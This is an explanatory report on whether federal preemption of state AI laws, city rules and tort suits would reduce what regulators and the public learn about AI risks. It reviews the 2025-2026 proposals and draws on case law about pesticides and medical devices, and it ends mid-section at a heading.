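# Does preempting state, local and tort rules weaken what society knows about AI risks?

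## What is preemption, and which AI rules would it remove?

Preemption means that federal law overrides state or local law. Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so it prevails when state law conflicts with it. Cities and counties get their powers from their states, so Congress can override their ordinances in the same way. Congress can also block injury lawsuits, because most of them rely on state law. Judges made much of that law, so a federal statute can end such a suit without repealing anything a legislature passed.

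Since 2025, members of Congress and the Trump administration have tried repeatedly to use this power on artificial intelligence. Their main argument is that a company selling one product nationwide would rather follow one set of rules. In November 2025, President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Opponents usually answer that residents would lose protection. A less familiar objection is that regulators, firms and the public might take longer to notice that a product does harm, because state laws require companies to disclose information, lawsuits make internal documents public, and people can compare places with different rules. The strength of this objection depends first on which rules a given federal text would remove.

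### How federal law displaces state law

Congress can preempt state law by saying so explicitly in a statute, which lawyers call express preemption. Judges then have to decide which state laws the wording covers, and small differences in drafting matter a good deal. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, describes the range of wordings in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary on one of the AI bills. A clause that overrides state laws "relating to" a subject covers any law connected to it. The CAN-SPAM Act, the federal statute on commercial e-mail, overrides a state law only if it "expressly regulates" the subject, so a judge needs to read only the text of the state law.

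Judges can also find preemption that Congress never spelled out, which is called implied preemption. It takes two forms. Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states; the usual example is nuclear plant safety. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. This second kind of conflict is harder to predict because a judge must first decide what Congress's goal was.

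A federal rule may set a floor or a ceiling on what states can require. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states set a higher one. Federal law on nutrition labels is a ceiling, since a state may not require a label that differs from the federal one. This distinction matters more than how strict the federal rule is, because even a strict ceiling stops states from requiring information that the federal government did not think to require.

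Statutes that preempt state law often contain a savings clause, which is meant to preserve certain state laws or lawsuits, but courts can still find some of these preempted. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court considered a federal car-safety statute with a savings clause for common-law liability, meaning liability under judge-made law. The Court held that the clause did not rule out implied conflict preemption, and it barred a suit over a missing airbag because the suit would have obstructed the regulator's plan to introduce airbags gradually.

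### What a tort suit is, and where preemption stops it

A tort is a wrong, such as carelessness or the sale of a defective product, for which an injured person can sue for damages. Two kinds of claim matter most for technology. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff argues that the company failed to take reasonable care. In a product liability claim, the plaintiff argues that the product had a defect in its design or manufacture, or that the maker failed to warn of a danger. Judges built most of tort law case by case, though legislatures have changed parts of it. It applies to products in general, including software.

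A suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what happened and why the law makes the defendant responsible. The defendant usually answers with a motion to dismiss, arguing that even if every alleged fact were true, the plaintiff would have no claim. If the judge disagrees, the case moves to discovery, where each side can compel the other to answer questions under oath and hand over documents, including e-mails, test results and complaints from other customers. Expert witnesses then give opinions on whether, for example, a safer design was feasible or the product caused the injury, and the judge can exclude opinions that don't rest on a reliable method. The defendant may ask for judgment without a trial if the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Most cases that get this far settle. A few reach a jury, and the losing side can appeal.

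Preemption is a defence that defendants normally raise as early as possible. If a judge accepts it on a motion to dismiss, the suit ends before the plaintiff's lawyers can obtain the company's documents through discovery. If the judge accepts it after discovery, the plaintiff still loses, but the lawyers have already read the documents. A preemption rule that takes a long factual inquiry to apply therefore blocks less information than one a judge can apply to the complaint alone.

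### What there is to remove

Federal law could displace state AI statutes, city AI rules and common-law suits over AI. The state statutes are the most visible. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, a critique of the White House's proposals, counts nearly 100 measures across 38 states. Three dominate the federal debate: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) to disclose how they manage the risk of catastrophe. There are fewer city rules; one example is New York City's requirement that employers commission bias audits of automated hiring tools. Common-law suits differ from both because they don't depend on legislation written for AI, so there is no AI-specific text to strike out.

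A federal clause can remove one type of rule (state, local or tort) and leave the others in force. Proposals from the past eighteen months differ considerably in which rules they would remove.

### What each federal proposal would remove

The first and broadest attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium that House Republicans put into the 2025 budget bill. It would have barred states and localities from enforcing any law that would "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, and it contained almost nothing to replace those laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that negotiators cut the period to five years before the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the provision. By November 2025 House Republican leaders were considering reviving it through the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal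 Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a critical report for the Center for American Progress.

In December 2025 Trump turned to an executive order. It told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. A president cannot repeal state laws, so they stayed in force unless a judge struck them down. The order also called for a legislative recommendation, because the national standard Trump wanted needs an act of Congress. Jung, who writes for the think tank TechFreedom, concludes that preemption will take a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches involved.

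The White House published that recommendation, a four-page framework, on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep laws of "general applicability", including those against fraud and those protecting children and consumers. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* described the approach as more nuanced than blanket preemption. But two of its terms were broad. States could not regulate AI development at all, because the framework considered it inherently interstate, and they could not penalise a developer for a "third party's unlawful conduct" involving its model. As Just Security points out, state tort law has long held manufacturers responsible for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely. The second term would threaten claims of this kind, such as a fraud victim's claim against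 a developer that had ignored an obvious weakness in the model the fraudster used.

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", and eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that the same clause covers local laws. In exchange, large developers would face federal disclosure and auditing duties. Rules on how businesses deploy or use AI would remain, as would injury suits. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the draft would preserve common-law remedies, "including product liability claims".

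Commentators disagreed about how many state statutes the June draft would have displaced. Some thought it would displace only the three frontier-safety laws and future laws like them. Bullock doubts that a court would stop there. The draft defined development to include setting training objectives, fine-tuning a model and deciding whether it is fit for release, and courts have often looked at what a state law does in practice, whatever its drafters called it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, Bullock's example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state child-safety law for chatbots could fall if companies could obey it only by retraining the model. Bullock considers the federal part of the draft the best yet proposed, but thinks the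 preemption clause made the draft as a whole worse than nothing.

The sponsors narrowed the clause in their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, which would bar states and their subdivisions from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the target, so the bar evidently covers existing laws despite the word "new". States would keep general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and control over their own purchasing. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, according to Capitol Releases, a site that republishes lawmakers' press releases. Americans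 for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill dropped the three-year limit and would restrict the states permanently.

The July text of the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, requires only frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report incidents to the federal government. The preemption clause protects anyone who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model of any size, and the incidents it covers include any "material failure of a safety mitigation". Read literally, the clause would stop a state from requiring a smaller developer to report such a failure to a state agency, even though no federal agency would receive the report either. A court might well read the clause more narrowly, because its heading refers to "frontier AI" and the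 sponsors describe the preemption as matched to what the Act itself governs.

On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed revisions that would make the bill's requirements a federal minimum that states could exceed, rather than a limit on what states can ask of developers. This would address much of the objection about lost state laws, but it would give up the uniformity that drew industry support.

The table sets the main texts against the three bodies of rules. It shows the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July.

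| Proposal | AI-specific state statutes | City rules | Injury suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all suspended, for ten years and later five | Suspended too | In doubt |
| Executive order, December 2025 | In force, but open to federal challenge and funding pressure | In force | Untouched |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Those that impose "undue burdens" or regulate development fall | Would depend on the statute Congress wrote | General claims survive; claims over third parties' misuse at risk |
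| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Those "specifically regulating" model development fall for three years | Same as for states | Kept by name |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers fall, with no end date | Same as for states | Survive as general law; licensed auditors mostly immune |

None of these proposals has become law, and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The next version will face different majorities. After the midterm elections, Claims Journal reported in *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) that Democrats intend to legislate on AI systems and data centres. Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, published on 1 December, that the party cannot wait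 until 2028 to deliver guardrails.

### Does a ban on "regulating" reach damages suits?

The two most recent texts preserve injury suits, one explicitly and one by implication. The 2025 moratorium was less clear. A future Congress may reuse the moratorium's wording, so it matters whether a state "regulates" a company when a jury orders the company to pay damages.

Supreme Court decisions point both ways on whether barring state regulation also bars claims for damages. In *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon*, a 1959 labour case, the Court reasoned that a state can regulate as effectively through an award of damages as through an order. A company that must pay each time a design injures someone will change the design. In *Kurns v. Railroad Friction Products* (2012), the Court applied that reasoning to locomotive equipment, a field that federal law occupies, and rejected a claim over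 asbestos in brake parts. Yet in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it allowed a claim for punitive damages over plutonium contamination, although no state may regulate nuclear safety. The majority acknowledged the tension and concluded that Congress had been willing to tolerate it.

Whether a preemption clause blocks tort suits can depend on its wording. *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) concerned a boating statute that barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" setting safety standards for boats and their equipment. The Court held unanimously that the phrase meant rules enacted by legislatures and agencies, and it allowed a suit over an engine sold without a propeller guard. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), a case about pesticide labels, the statute preempted state "requirements", and the Court read that word to include common-law duties. The June draft used the boating statute's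 phrase, "law or regulation". The July bill is broader and covers any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement", and its preemption section has no sentence about common-law remedies.

Suppose a frontier model contributes to a disaster, and a survivor sues the developer for failing to disclose what its own tests had found. The suit asks a court to enforce a duty to disclose information about catastrophic risk, a subject the FRONTIER Act bars states from regulating. The developer would cite *Bates* to argue that the claim is preempted. The survivor would answer, in the words of the bill's savings clause, that negligence law is "generally applicable" and does "not target artificial intelligence developers". The survivor has the stronger argument, because the same duty to warn applies to ordinary products such as I-beams, but a defendant with a great deal at stake would certainly still argue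 preemption. A claim that the model's design was defective would be less likely to be preempted, because design is not among the listed subjects. Suits over the death or injury of one person would be even less likely to be preempted, because the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

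Which rules survive depends on the exception for generally applicable law, and Just Security doubts that the exception can settle the question. The phrase comes from constitutional doctrine on religious freedom and has no history in preemption statutes. It is also unclear at what level of generality a court should apply it. For example, a rule that employers must audit hiring software for bias enforces an ordinary ban on discrimination, but its text is about AI. Negligence and product liability are safely exempt only as long as no legislature adapts them to AI. A state that declared chatbots to be products, to settle an argument developers are already making in court, might lose the exemption, so the exception discourages states from fixing the common law it preserves.

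### Liability shields and implied conflict

Congress can also block lawsuits by granting particular defendants immunity, without preempting a whole body of law. The FRONTIER Act does this for the private auditors, called independent verification organisations, that the largest developers would have to hire. A licensed auditor would be immune under federal and state law from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The one exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally require. As a matter of law, an auditor that had followed the Act and the regulator's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The plaintiff could obtain no discovery until the auditor had had a chance to seek dismissal and the judge had ruled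 on any such motion. There is a reasonable case for this shield, since few firms would audit a frontier model if one missed danger could bankrupt them. But a plaintiff would look for early warnings in the auditor's working papers, and the same bill exempts assessment reports held by the government from public-records requests.

Implied conflict is harder to foresee, because judges would find it years after enactment. The FRONTIER Act asks auditors to assess whether a developer's precautions make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and juries weigh much the same things in many design-defect cases. A developer that had passed its federal assessment could argue that a verdict against it second-guesses a judgment that Congress assigned to auditors, and *Geier* shows that a savings clause need not defeat such an argument. Two features of the bill weaken the argument. A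 private auditor's opinion lacks the legal force of an agency rule, and the Commerce Department's rules would be "minimum requirements", which implies that other law may demand more. The risk of preemption would grow if a later Congress replaced private assessment with federal approval of each model, since the developer could then point to a government decision that its product was safe enough to release.

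The recent bills put state disclosure, audit and incident-reporting statutes at direct risk, and injury suits at risk mainly through loose wording, immunities and later rulings. These statutes and suits each produce a different kind of information. The rest of this report must establish how much of that information regulators, companies and the public would lose, and whether a federal system would supply it instead.

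## How could a lawsuit produce knowledge that regulators lack?

Much of what a regulator knows about a product comes from the company that makes it, in test results before sale and injury reports afterwards. A lawsuit starts with an injured person, who has a strong reason to find out what went wrong, and a court can order the company to hand over documents that no official has asked for. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades about how much lawsuits add to what regulators know, mostly over pesticides and drugs, and some think lawsuits also give companies a reason not to learn about their products' risks.

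### From an injury to a safer product

A real case illustrates the steps. Richard Ferebee worked at a federal agricultural research centre in Maryland, where he began spraying the weedkiller paraquat in 1977. He often got it on his skin, and once spent several hours walking behind a tractor whose spray drenched his head and arms. By his own account, he became short of breath later that year. In 1979 a specialist diagnosed pulmonary fibrosis, or scarring of the lungs. Ferebee died in 1982, and his children and estate pursued the claim against Chevron, the only company distributing paraquat in the United States. The D.C. Circuit's *Richard Leander Ferebee, Jr., et al. v. Chevron Chemical Company* (1984), a federal appeals decision, describes what the jury heard.

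Chevron maintained that paraquat harmed people within days or weeks of contact or not at all. Two lung specialists who had treated Ferebee disagreed. His illness did not fit that pattern, and they had to explain it to treat him. The appeals court accepted that they might have been "the first alert enough to recognize such a case". An agency that relied on a study of slow paraquat poisoning would have had to wait longer for evidence.

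A lawsuit can also reveal what the company knew. The jury saw evidence, some of it from Chevron's incident reports, that paraquat on the skin had injured or killed people abroad. By 1976 Chevron had learned of a man in New Guinea who died two days after someone painted his back with it, and of a Malaysian worker who died ten days after spilling it on his lap. The label warned of skin irritation but did not mention lung disease. Discovery is meant to bring out such records, but if a company has already sent them to its regulator, only the public learns something new.

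Experts then test the product or interpret the evidence. In Ferebee's case, the experts on both sides used similar diagnostic methods but drew opposite conclusions. The jury believed his doctors and awarded his children $60,000. Chevron objected that the science was too new, but the court replied that a plaintiff need not wait until a "statistically significant" number of people have been injured. A court can therefore act on weaker evidence than a regulator would normally want, but it can also be wrong more easily. The court in Ferebee's case itself distinguished legally sufficient evidence from scientific certainty.

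The trial record can lead a regulator to reopen its review, competitors to check their own products for the same fault, and buyers to choose other products. The company may then redesign the product or strengthen its warning. A damages verdict doesn't require it to do either, and a company facing a single award of $60,000 might well prefer to pay, but the prospect of many similar claims gives it a reason to change.

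The process can stop at any point. Many injured people never sue, and those who do may settle on terms that keep the documents private. If preemption ends the suit before discovery, the public learns only what the plaintiff already knew or suspected.

### Why an agency might not already know

Wendy Wagner (2006) argues in *When All Else Fails* that litigation is sometimes the only way to make products safe when manufacturers conceal the information needed to judge them. Without it, she says, people might still be using products they now know to be extremely dangerous. She is disputing the prevailing view among legal scholars that agencies are better than courts at making products safe.

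Lawsuits can uncover what a company has concealed because plaintiffs' lawyers search differently from agencies. An agency typically asks every company for the same categories of data. It can demand more, but it first needs a reason for suspicion, and it has many other products to watch. A plaintiff's lawyer investigates one company over one injury, usually for a share of any award, and can ask for the e-mails in which engineers discussed a problem before anyone wrote a formal report. This advantage is largest when the company knows something it has not told the agency, and much smaller when the company has disclosed everything. Discovery also can't produce a study that nobody has done.

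When a technology is new, the regulator may also not yet know which questions to ask. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Catherine Sharkey (2024) quotes Robert Califf, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as saying that large language models had "got to be regulated". Califf said the leading companies agreed, but even they had no good suggestions for how to do it. Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, thinks tort law is well suited to such a "transitional" period. She describes a feedback loop between tort liability and regulation. People who suffer harm sue, their lawsuits show which risks are real, and companies respond by trying different precautions. Regulators can eventually turn the best of these into uniform rules.

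Sharkey's example is fracking, in which energy companies pump fluid into shale at high pressure to release oil and gas. When the practice began, nobody knew how much it threatened groundwater or health, so a regulator could hardly have written good rules in advance. Thomas Merrill, another law professor, replied to Sharkey that many of the feared harms never occurred. A period of open liability can therefore also correct exaggerated fears that a strict early rule might have made permanent. But fracking is weak evidence for the loop, because a harm that doesn't occur leaves few lawsuits for a regulator to learn from.

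Sharkey's argument bears on when Congress should preempt as well as whether it should. Regulators can learn the most from lawsuits before an agency has worked out its rules, and AI regulation is still at that stage. Her argument is weaker against preemption after regulators have a working system for monitoring products in use. Even then, she would keep product liability, which works alongside federal regulation for many medical products.

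### How courts adopted the idea and then limited it

Chevron also argued that federal approval of paraquat's label ruled out Ferebee's suit. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument, partly because suits over injuries that nobody had yet traced to a pesticide could expose new dangers. The manufacturer might then ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to approve a fuller label, or the EPA might require one.

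The same reasoning appeared two decades later in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences LLC*, the pesticide-label case. Texas peanut farmers alleged that a weedkiller had stunted their crops in certain soils. The Court let their claims about the label continue so long as state law demanded no more than federal law did, and said that "tort suits can serve as a catalyst" for better labels. The facts fit this reasoning well, because the EPA had chosen not to review whether pesticides worked as advertised and the farmers were raising a question the agency had not examined.

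In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court extended the idea to medicines. Diana Levine lost an arm to gangrene after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug, and the Court upheld her verdict against the manufacturer. It noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor some 11,000 drugs, and wrote that state suits "uncover unknown drug hazards". Levine's own case did not uncover one, because the label already warned of gangrene. The dispute was over whether the label should have steered clinicians to a safer way of giving the drug. In all these cases, the judges were explaining why Congress might have wanted suits to continue, and had not measured how often suits reveal new information.

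In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, decided in June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a danger that the EPA had already examined. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about twenty years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. But the EPA had repeatedly concluded that Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, was unlikely to cause cancer, and had approved the label without a warning. The Court held, seven to two, that federal law barred Durnell's claim. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned for the majority that a manufacturer must use the label the EPA has approved, so a state-law duty to add a warning is "in addition to or different from" the federal requirement. He distinguished *Bates* on the ground that the EPA had not reviewed effectiveness in that case, whereas it reviews safety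 thoroughly.

Durnell's lawyers objected that new evidence might emerge after the EPA had approved a label. Kavanaugh answered that the agency does "not sit in an information-free silo". Manufacturers must report new information about harmful effects or face civil and criminal penalties. The EPA can demand more data at any time and must review each registration every fifteen years. Anyone with new evidence can petition the agency and challenge a refusal in court. This seriously challenges the claim that agencies can't learn without lawsuits. But petitioners must rely on evidence they already have, without the discovery process that lets plaintiffs obtain evidence from the company.

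Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, repeated the "catalyst" passage in dissent and credited suits with an "information-forcing effect". She also pointed out that an approved label can be wrong. Her example was a label for one Roundup product, which the EPA approved in 1999 without a warning that the product could leak. But the agency soon corrected its own mistake when it decided that the product could leak or spray onto the user, and fined Monsanto.

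The majority held that the statute's wording settled the matter, without denying that lawsuits can produce information. In The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), the law professor Michael Herz warns against drawing larger conclusions about preemption from a decision that depended on one provision of one statute. Plaintiffs can still sue over Roundup on theories other than failure to warn. Even so, the ruling shows how much protection an AI developer could gain from federal approval of its exact safety warnings if Congress put a similar clause in an AI law.

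### When liability rewards ignorance

Discovery gives plaintiffs access to what a company knows, which gives the company a reason to avoid learning about dangers. A test that reveals a danger may save lives, but it also creates a document that a plaintiff can later show a jury.

Wagner (1997) made this case in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, nine years before her defence of litigation. She reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce, and held the common law partly responsible. A person who develops cancer decades after exposure must produce scientific research linking the disease to the product. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but any danger it finds gives the victim the missing proof. If it does no research, the victim usually can't prove the link and the company pays nothing. Courts also don't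 reliably protect companies whose testing was exemplary, so Wagner concluded that the rational choice for a manufacturer is to remain ignorant of its product's dangers.

No legal rule could fill every gap in the evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, an experimenter would need to feed it to three million animals and keep three million more for comparison. Wagner's complaint was about what she called preventable uncertainty, meaning questions that reasonable testing would answer, and mainly about latent harms. If an injury is immediate, or if only one product causes a particular rare disease, the victim can often prove the cause without the manufacturer's research.

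Courts can partly counter a company's incentive to avoid learning about risks. Ferebee's jury had to decide whether Chevron "knew, or should have known" of the danger, and a company judged by that standard can't escape liability simply by declining to look. In a 1992 article, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed how liability affects the incentive to learn about risk. A company that must pay for every injury it causes, careless or not, profits from learning how to prevent injuries. If it must pay only when it was careless, its incentive to learn depends on whether judges also consider if it should have investigated. Shavell's result assumes that the company will pay for the harm it does, but Wagner argues that companies often don't pay for latent harms because nobody can prove what caused them.

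Wagner's two articles are compatible. Lawsuits are good at extracting what a company already knows and much worse at making it learn about slow or diffuse harms. Preempting the suits would remove the penalty for testing without giving companies a reason to test. Wagner found that markets and regulators weren't giving them one either, so preemption would help only if it came with a duty to test.

For AI, a lawsuit could examine a user's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, where the logs may show what the system produced. A gradual loss of skill or judgement across millions of users would be very hard for any one plaintiff to prove, and a developer that studied it would be gathering evidence against itself.

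### Whether markets and regulators are enough

Even if lawsuits reveal dangers, they may add too little to justify their cost. In 1984, Shavell set out a general way to compare liability with regulation. Liability has the advantage when companies understand their risks better than officials do, and it costs less to run because courts act only after someone is hurt. Regulation has the advantage when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or would probably escape suit because the harm is widely spread or hard to trace. He concluded that using both would often be best for society. By these criteria, regulation is better suited to an AI catastrophe, since the damage could exceed any developer's assets, while liability is better suited to everyday injuries from chatbots and other AI products.

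Shavell's framework shows when the threat of a suit makes a company act on what it knows. If the company responds by quietly fixing a defect, buyers are safer but regulators and competitors learn nothing about it.

Polinsky and Shavell were more sceptical in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They argued that lawsuits should get credit only for the safety they add, because companies already lose sales when consumers think a product is dangerous, and many must also meet safety regulations. Researchers had studied the effect of product liability on a few widely sold products and found no measurable improvement in safety for any of them. For every dollar that reached a victim, the two sides together spent more than a dollar on legal costs. The argument does not depend on juries or courts misapplying the law. Polinsky and Shavell thought the case for liability was stronger for products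 with small markets, which attract less attention, and stronger still when a company injures strangers, who can't punish it by shopping elsewhere.

The tort scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They called the evidence "surprisingly scant", consisting of anecdotes about falling sales, a few inconclusive studies and some economic theory. They doubted that any body of law could pass the test that product liability had supposedly failed, and they saw no reason to trust markets and regulators so much. They also objected that the analysis left out the basic principle that a person wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold the manufacturer accountable. That principle may be enough to justify keeping the suits, but it doesn't show whether they produce knowledge.

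The sceptics' argument has a gap on that narrower question, because consumers can avoid a dangerous product only if they know about the danger, and a lawsuit may be how they find out. The painkiller Tylenol, one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, lost much of its market in 1982 after someone put cyanide in its capsules and people died. The deaths were sudden and made national news, so buyers learned of them without a lawsuit. If the drug had instead raised the rate of a common disease, the market would have reacted much more slowly. The studies of safety don't settle the question either. They measured whether liability made products safer overall, and the effect of an occasional lawsuit that revealed an important danger could easily be too small to see in that average.

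Polinsky and Shavell were most sceptical of lawsuits over widely sold products. A popular chatbot resembles those products, and journalists and regulators already watch it closely. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, there is a stronger case for letting someone sue if they lose money to a fraudster using the same model, because that victim is not the developer's customer.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference lawsuits could make if they reveal defects that an agency would miss. Suppose a product has a serious hidden defect. Each year the agency has a 10% chance of finding it, and lawsuits have an independent 15% chance. The probability that both miss it in a given year is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, so the probability that it stays hidden for five years is 0.765^5, or about 26%. With the agency alone, that probability is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

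This calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, so that lawyers are just as likely to find the defect when the agency has missed it. But lawyers often look for clients after a recall or a published report of injuries, as they have with medical devices. If they sued only after the agency had announced a defect, their suits might win compensation but would not lead to earlier discovery.

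| Who is looking | Chance of finding the defect each year | Chance it is still hidden after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Agency alone | 10% | 59% |
| Agency, plus independent suits at 15% | 23.5% | 26% |
| Agency, plus suits that only follow its announcements | 10% | 59% |
| Agency, plus suits with a 5% independent chance | 14.5% | 46% |
| Agency alone, weakened because it used to learn from suits | 7% | 70% |
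| Stronger agency, no suits | 23.5% | 26% |

The last two rows show how preemption could change the agency itself. If officials rely on court documents for some of their leads, blocking suits would slow them down too. But a federal law that paired preemption with better testing and reporting could make up the whole loss if it raised the agency's yearly chance from 10% to 23.5%. These figures leave out false alarms, which would lower the value of either search.

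The two weedkiller cases differ in this respect. Ferebee's doctors linked his illness to paraquat by examining him, and may have been the first to recognise such a case. A public body raised the alarm about Roundup in 2015, when the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen. The EPA then re-examined the evidence and kept to its view, and Durnell did not sue until 2019.

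The Roundup suits still brought out material that the agency's review had not made public. A brief that the Center for Food Safety (2026) and other groups filed in Durnell's case cites newspaper and radio reports from March 2017 on internal Monsanto documents and e-mails, some of which a court had unsealed. But the litigation did not settle whether glyphosate causes cancer. According to The Regulatory Review, a dozen juries have found that Roundup caused the plaintiffs' illness, and Monsanto has settled more than 100,000 claims for about $11 billion. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union, however, agree with the EPA that glyphosate is not carcinogenic. Lawsuits can follow someone else's warning and still add independent evidence about what a company knew. To judge their value fairly, one has to consider separately who noticed the danger first and what the documents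 added.

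## What happened to medical devices when many lawsuits were barred?

In 2008, the Supreme Court barred most injury suits over medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review, while suits over devices that had passed a lighter review continued as before. The FDA oversees both groups, and often the same companies make them. If lawsuits uncover information that no other source provides, people should have learned later, or learned less, about defects in the protected devices than about defects in the others. The comparison is imperfect because the protected devices tend to be riskier and the FDA knows more about them from the start.

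### Two ways onto the market

Until 1976, the federal government reviewed new drugs before sale but not new medical devices. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that doctors inserted in the uterus, drew attention to this gap. About 2.2 million American women used it between 1970 and 1974. A congressional report linked it to 16 deaths and 25 miscarriages by mid-1975, and by early 1976 users had filed more than 500 lawsuits. Some states had begun to regulate devices themselves, including California, which passed a law in 1970 requiring approval before sale.

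Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which sort devices by risk into Class I (such as elastic bandages), Class II (powered wheelchairs) and Class III (replacement heart valves). Congress intended new Class III devices to go through premarket approval (PMA). The manufacturer submits every study of the device that it knows of or should know of, along with the design, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The FDA approves the device only if it finds a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, after weighing the probable benefits against the probable injuries. After approval, the manufacturer generally needs permission for any change that affects safety, though it can make some safety improvements while the FDA considers them.

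The lighter route, 510(k) clearance, began as an exception. Congress let devices already on sale in 1976 stay on the market, and it did not want to shield their makers from competition while new devices awaited approval. A new device can therefore skip PMA if it is "substantially equivalent" to an older one. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted that the FDA asks only about equivalence, "regardless of how unsafe or ineffective" the older device may be. In the 1980s the agency spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 hours on a PMA. By 1990s estimates, a 510(k) cost the manufacturer at most $2,000 and a PMA at least $111,000. The exception had become the usual route by 2005, when the FDA cleared 3,148 devices and gave premarket approval to 32.

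The 1976 statute also contains a preemption clause, which bars states from imposing "any requirement" concerning a device's safety that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The clause does not mention lawsuits, and federal courts disagreed about whether a verdict against a manufacturer counted as a requirement.

### Why Lohr could sue and Riegel could not

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) concerned Lora Lohr, who needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed in 1990. Her doctor suspected that the failure was caused by the lead, the wire that carries the pacemaker's signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead through its 510(k) process in 1982, but had told Medtronic that clearance was not an endorsement of the lead's safety. Lohr alleged that Medtronic knew of earlier failures and had not warned her or her doctors.

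The Court let her suit go ahead. The FDA had compared the lead with older ones but had never required it to take any particular form. Federal rules on manufacturing and labelling did apply, but they covered nearly every device on the market, and the Court thought them too general to displace state negligence law.

In 1996, Charles Riegel's doctor put a Medtronic balloon catheter, a PMA device, into his diseased coronary artery and inflated it five times, to a pressure of ten atmospheres. The label gave a limit of eight and advised against using the catheter in arteries as calcified as Riegel's. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that federal law barred his claims. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned for the majority that PMA is a safety review of a particular device, and that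 the manufacturer must then make the device almost exactly as the FDA approved it. A jury verdict that the design was unsafe would in effect require a different catheter.

Riegel's side also argued that an FDA regulation protected negligence claims. The regulation exempts state requirements "of general applicability" from preemption, and negligence law applies to every kind of product. The FDA replied that the exemption did not cover duties of care that bear directly on a device's design. Scalia found the agency's explanation unconvincing, but he concluded that the regulation could not change what the statute meant. The FRONTIER Act's savings clause uses similar words, and because it would be part of the statute itself, it would give people injured by AI a better argument than Riegel had.

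### The FDA's view and the jury's

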